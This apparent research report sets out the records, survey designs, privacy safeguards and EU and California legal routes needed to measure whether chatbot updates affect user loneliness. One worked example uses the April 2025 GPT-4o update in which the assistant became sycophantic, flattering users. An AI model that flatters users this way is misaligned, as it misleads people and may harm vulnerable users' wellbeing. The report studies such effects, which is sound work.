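To find out whether a new version of an assistant made people lonelier, an analyst has to know who got it, when and why they got it, how it behaved, and how those people were doing before and after. A company already keeps some of these records to run its product. The table lists the records needed for the designs in the earlier sections.

| Record | Designs that need it | What fails without it |
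|---|---|---|
| Exposure log: the model, hidden instructions, persona setting, memory and any rerouting behind each reply | All | Nobody knows which behavior a person received |
| Assigned version, with the date and probability of assignment | Persona experiments, encouragement, holdouts | Analysts compare people by the version they used, which brings selection back |
| Rollout and rollback times for each account and region | Updates, staggered rollouts, retirements | People still waiting for an update count as exposed |
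| Announcement dates, separate from the dates of the changes | Updates, retirements, age limits | Distress in advance becomes part of the baseline |
| Scores for warmth, flattery and similar traits from an unchanging scorer | Updates, persona experiments | A new scorer looks like a change in behavior |
| Saved copies of each model and its instructions | Updates, retirements | Nobody can test a withdrawn version later |
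| Characteristics recorded before exposure | Follow-up studies, subgroup analyses, comparisons of free and paying users | People change groups because of the treatment |
| Repeated wellbeing surveys of a random sample | All | Engagement is the only outcome left |
| Departures, silence and switching | All, especially retirements and abstention | Losing the loneliest users looks like an improvement |

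### Recording what each user received

The exposure log has to record more than the model's name, because an assistant's behavior can change while the model stays the same. On the night of 27 April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behavior by editing its system prompt. A simple solution is to give every combination of model, system prompt and safety filters its own version code, and to keep a separate list explaining the codes. For each reply, the log then needs only the account, the time, the version code, the persona setting, and whether the assistant could draw on earlier conversations.

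Rerouting happens when one model answers a message that the user sent to another, for example because the user has reached a limit or the conversation looks risky. It can shrink the measured effect of an experiment most among the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a warm persona raises loneliness by 0.20 SD among vulnerable users who get it in every reply, but a safety system sends 40% of their messages to a more cautious model. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured effect will be 0.12 SD. Without a record of rerouting, the company might conclude that the persona is safer than it is and remove the rerouting.

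A company would need to log each user's chance of getting an update if that chance differs between users. Suppose a company gives an update to half of 1,000 free users and a tenth of 1,000 paying users, chosen at random within each plan. Free users average 44 for loneliness, paying users average 40, and the update has no effect. The 600 people with the update average 43.3 and the other 1,400 average 41.4, so the update appears to add almost 2 points. To correct this, the analyst weights each person by one divided by their chance of getting the version they got. Among people with the update, a paying user then counts ten times and a free user twice, and the averages with and without the update both come to 42. The correction is easy if the company recorded the chances, but may be impossible if an engineer changed them halfway through without recording the change.

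Plans and other user characteristics need dates too. If a database holds only each account's current plan, anyone who subscribed in August 2025 to get GPT-4o back would appear to have always been a subscriber. The company should save a copy of these fields before each major change to the assistant.

Do and colleagues separately recorded the announcement, the date the change took effect, and any later rollback or relaunch for each of the 30 disruptions they studied. They had to rely on company statements and news reports, but a company could record when each user first saw a retirement notice and use this to identify who knew about the retirement before answering a survey.

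### Scoring behavior over time

The scores measure the first stage, which is how much an update changed the assistant's behavior. Phang and colleagues built 25 automated classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation. Most of these questions are about the user, but six are about the assistant's messages, such as whether they include pet names or personal questions. They published the classifiers' instructions online, so anyone with a set of conversations can apply them.

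When the team analyzed its experiment, it marked a conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier. This makes longer conversations more likely to be marked positive by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 39% of those with fifty. An update that made people chat for longer would therefore seem to make the assistant more affectionate. Scoring a random sample of individual replies avoids this problem.

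The scorer must also stay the same. If an update lowers flattery from 5.0 to 4.5 on a 10-point scale, but the company switches that month to a scoring model that rates everything 0.7 points higher, the log will show a rise to 5.2. A company that doesn't want to run an old scorer forever can have the old and new scorers rate the same few thousand replies, then subtract the average difference from the new scores.

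Scores also depend on what users write. If replies average 8 for warmth in emotional conversations and 4 in all others, average warmth rises from 4.2 to 4.4 when the emotional share grows from 5% to 10%, even if the assistant hasn't changed. To separate changes in the assistant from changes in what users write, the company can run a fixed set of test conversations through every new version, inside the product and not only through the API. It can then use the test results to compare versions and the sampled replies to see what users received.

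Analysts shouldn't measure a person's exposure to warmth by the warmth of the replies she receives. The assistant replies more warmly to a grieving woman than to a man asking about spreadsheets, so people who receive warm replies will look lonelier whatever effect warmth has. Analysts can avoid this problem by using the average warmth score that her version of the assistant received on the fixed tests, which she had no influence on.

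### Surveying a random sample

Most companies would find it easiest to show a survey when someone opens the app, but this overrepresents heavy users. Suppose a tenth of users open the app every day and average 50 on a loneliness scale, while the rest open it on 4 days out of 28 and average 40. The true average is 41, but heavy users make up 44% of the people who see the survey on any given day, so the survey's average is 44.4. If an update then leads the light users to open the app on 6 days instead of 4, the survey's average falls by a point to 43.4, even though nobody's loneliness has changed.

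The pop-up survey by Phang and colleagues also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so people who never used the website could not take part, even though the voice mode under study was at first available only on phones.

A better method is to draw a random sample from the list of accounts and send the questions by email or phone notification, whether or not the person has used the assistant lately. The company could divide the sample into four panels and survey one each week, so that it asks each person every four weeks but gets new figures weekly. If one person in twenty responds, 62,000 invitations a week would bring in about 3,100 answers, the number needed to detect a difference of 0.10 SD between two equal groups. The four panels would contain 248,000 accounts, about 0.03% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

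With a response rate that low, the people who answer may differ from other users. The company should record every invitation, including those that got no reply, then pay a random tenth of the nonresponders to answer. If they are much lonelier than the volunteers, the published average needs correcting. A difference that grows after an update suggests that the update changed who responds.

#### People who go quiet

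A company can see that someone closed an account or stopped using it, but not why. They may have moved to a competitor, made new friends or become too depressed to bother. The company can find out only by surveying them, which is another reason to reach people outside the app.

Some users who leave will ask the company to delete their data. The company can do so and still keep a count of departures from each assigned group, which is enough to calculate the trimming share for the Lee bounds in section five.

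### One user during the April 2025 update

The example below combines the records for an invented user, who had a free ChatGPT account and received about 12 replies a day in early April 2025. The dates follow OpenAI's description of the sycophantic update, but the flattery scores are made up.

| Dates | What answered her | Flattery score | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 April | Earlier version | 3.0 | 12 a day |
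| 25–27 April | Update, original system prompt | 6.0 | 50 |
| 26 April | Smaller model, after she reached a limit | 3.0 | 10 |
| 28 April | Update, revised system prompt | 4.5 | 20 |
| From 29 April | Earlier version | 3.0 | 12 a day |

Her extra exposure to flattery is the number of replies multiplied by how far each version scored above the one it replaced:

50 × (6.0 − 3.0) + 10 × (3.0 − 3.0) + 20 × (4.5 − 3.0) = 180 points

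A researcher who had only her message count and the update's dates would assume all 80 replies came from the original update, and get 240.

Even 180 is the wrong number for comparing her with other people, because it includes her extra use during the update. As in section six, the analyst should rely on her earlier habits and calculate what she would have received at her usual rate:

3 days × 12 × 3.0 + 1 day × 12 × 1.5 = 126 points

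This predicted exposure depends only on the company's schedule and her earlier habits. The other 54 points come from her behavior during the update, which counts as an outcome.

She scored 41 for loneliness on 9 April and 42 on 7 May. OpenAI hadn't announced the update before the first score, so knowing about it in advance couldn't have affected that score. A 1-point rise in one person means nothing, so the analyst would compare the average change among many users with high and low predicted exposure. Exposure varies mostly with how much people normally use ChatGPT, and heavy users' loneliness may already have been changing differently. Among people with the same habits, exposure varied only because OpenAI took about a day to release the update and about a day to withdraw it. One more day with the original update would have added 36 points to the predicted exposure of someone like her. If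 the order of release was random, that comparison would be fair, but even with good records, one day of flattery is unlikely to have a measurable effect on loneliness.

### What outsiders can see

ChatGPT users can usually see the name of the model they selected, but no version identifier shows whether the company has changed the model's instructions since yesterday. That is why Naito studied only the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal. Outsiders also can't see whether an account is part of a test.

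Public posts can still give early warning. Dai and colleagues developed a monitoring method that uses only the Reddit posts available up to each day, and found that it would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. But posts can't show what any one person received, and Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population.

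Attaching a version code to each reply would solve much of this with little effort. Researchers already collect transcripts that users donate. With the codes, they could group the transcripts by version, ask the donors about their wellbeing, and see when an unannounced change began. The code wouldn't have to reveal the system prompt. If a company worried that frequent new codes would expose its tests to competitors, it could delay publishing what each code means.

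#### What companies publish

OpenAI publishes more about wellbeing than most of its competitors, but the information is spread across separate publications. Its release notes list new models and features, and it later published an account of the April 2025 rollback, with dates. Its figures on psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional attachment are for a typical week in 2025 and aren't broken down by model version. Its joint study with MIT linked a survey to users' accounts, but only one time. Its report on teenagers covers how much time they spent but not how they felt.

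No AI company appears to publish a regular measure of its users' wellbeing or a history of its assistant's scores for warmth and flattery. The score history would be much easier to start with because it needs no personal data, and an outside group could check it by running the same test conversations. Naito recommends clear change logs and optional surveys about how much users would miss a model. Companies could use such surveys to find attached users before retiring a model, though the surveys would have the same limits as the dependence scales in section one.

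### Privacy

A log that links loneliness scores to private conversations would be among the most sensitive records a company could hold, but much of the research doesn't require keeping the conversations. Phang and colleagues used software to label conversations by category, such as whether they suggested loneliness. For the study, they stored only the labels and an internal user number, and no person read the text.

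Storing labels and deleting the conversation text keeps people's words private, but it has two drawbacks. A label saying that someone seems lonely or dependent is itself sensitive, and may be wrong. And once the text is gone, nobody can apply a better classifier to it. Saving old versions of the model largely fixes the second problem for the assistant's side of the conversation, because researchers can run new tests on them without any user's messages. A questionnaire usually measures users' loneliness better than a label does, and people can decline to answer it.

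#### Consent, retention and aggregation

Users should agree separately to answer surveys and to let researchers link their answers to their usage logs. Ideally, the company asks for both before it assigns users to versions of the assistant. If it asks afterwards, people who dislike the new version may refuse more often, which would bias the comparison in the same way as uneven dropout.

A company can keep version lists and test scores indefinitely. After three months, it could reduce the reply-by-reply log to weekly counts for each account, such as 50 replies from one version and 20 from another, which would have been detailed enough for the invented user above. It could delete the key linking survey answers to accounts when a study ends. To study effects over several years, it would need to keep the key for that long, and participants should know this when they agree to take part.

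A company can share many results without releasing individual records. In a randomized experiment, outsiders can calculate the effect and its margin of error from the number of people in each group and the average and standard deviation of their scores. Averages can still reveal individuals if the groups are small. Suppose a company reports an average loneliness score of 42.0 for 50 people, then 41.6 for the 49 who remain after one woman leaves. If the others' scores haven't changed, hers was 50 × 42.0 − 49 × 41.6, or about 62, give or take 5 points for rounding. Companies can prevent this by withholding figures for small groups and adding a little random noise to the rest.

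Analyses that follow individuals, such as person fixed effects, need detailed data. A secure processing environment lets researchers work on such data without taking a copy away. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the procedure for researchers' access to platform data, requires the operator of such an environment to give each researcher an individual login, limit them to the data in the approved request, keep logs of who accessed what, and provide enough computing power for the research. Without the computing requirement, a company could comply with the rules and still make the analysis impracticable.

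#### Using vulnerability to target people

Results that would help a company protect vulnerable users could also help it profit from those users. If a study found that lonely people become most attached to a warm persona, a company could give them more notice before it retires the model, or offer to let them pay to keep it.

Advertising also gives a company a financial reason to learn when people are easiest to persuade. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that OpenAI has announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe. That doesn't mean OpenAI will use signs of distress to choose which ads to show.

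Removing names offers little protection, because the company can match an internal user number to the account. The research data should be in a separate system that the advertising, pricing and product teams can't query, and researchers should report effects for groups and not send individual vulnerability scores back to the product. An outside auditor could check the access logs. To offer help to people in crisis without identifying them, researchers can show helpline details to everyone who takes the survey.

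These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a company with a record of misusing data should probably not hold the survey answers. A university could collect the answers instead, and the company could send it exposure records only for people who had agreed.

### The EU's researcher access rules

In the EU, the Digital Services Act may soon give outside researchers a legal route to some of these records. The Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users there. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental wellbeing.

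It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. It is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a breakup is mostly using ordinary chat, which may not be covered. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU fall outside these rules, even if their users are strongly attached to them.

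*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get a company's data. Researchers who meet certain criteria can ask the company directly for publicly accessible data, but this would help little with an assistant because conversations are private. Vetted researchers can also request internal data if the request is limited, necessary and proportionate to the research. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organization, be independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.

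Several rows of the logging table resemble examples of internal data in the regulation's preamble, such as individual histories of what users saw and how they engaged with it, the results of A/B tests on new features, and changelogs. The preamble also lists data on ad targeting and profiling, which researchers could use to check whether a company was targeting vulnerable people. The list was written with social media in mind, and no one has established that a history of what users saw includes the version code behind each chatbot reply.

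The rules give researchers access only to data that exist, and a company can object to a request on the grounds that it never recorded the data. The access procedure doesn't require OpenAI to survey its users' wellbeing. The rules also don't let researchers choose which version of the assistant each user gets. With OpenAI's records alone, researchers could study how updates changed the assistant's behavior and how people used it, but not how they affected loneliness.

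The most promising approach is to combine data sources, which the European Commission expressly anticipates. A university could survey its own panel of European ChatGPT users every month, then request the exposure records of members who consent. This would provide both the wellbeing and the exposure data needed to study an update or retirement. The panel would have to be running before the change, but the university could request the records later, provided that OpenAI still had them. The procedure can be slow. The national regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to send a request to the company, and an objection followed by mediation can add several more months, so a company that deleted its exposure log after 90 days could have nothing left to share.

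### California's companion chatbot laws

California's rules cover companies too small for the DSA. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and voice-activated speakers. The law names no products, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT seems to fit the definition because many people use it for more than work.

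From 1 July 2027, each operator must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describes its protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. It may contain only these two items and no personal information. The office will publish the data.

A yearly total of referrals wouldn't support any of the designs, because it has no dates or model versions and can't be turned into a rate without the number of users. Suppose a chatbot normally makes 1,000 referrals a day, and a bad update doubles this for four days. The yearly total rises from 365,000 to 369,000, about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. The total would also rise if the company made its detection more sensitive, which might be an improvement. Comparing companies would reintroduce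 selection bias, since a service popular with distressed people will make more referrals.

Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, so some may have better internal data than they publish. Monthly referrals for each version, alongside the number of active users, would at least show when something had changed. Lawmakers would have to amend the law to add those figures to the required report, but a company could publish them voluntarily.

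A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, concerns children. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans, and obliges operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists an amendment to the section of the 2025 law that contains operators' safety duties, but none to its reporting section. A summary of the bill on a CalMatters site describes independent audits. The state's attorney general can request the audit reports for cause and must keep them confidential. The audits would check whether an operator follows the law, so an operator could pass without knowing whether its users were better off.

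The time limits could be more informative than the reports. Because the limits apply only to minors, researchers could repeat section seven's comparison around the 18th birthday and estimate the effect of using a chatbot less, rather than losing access to it. They would need users' true ages, the date each account's limit began, and wellbeing surveys that started before that date.
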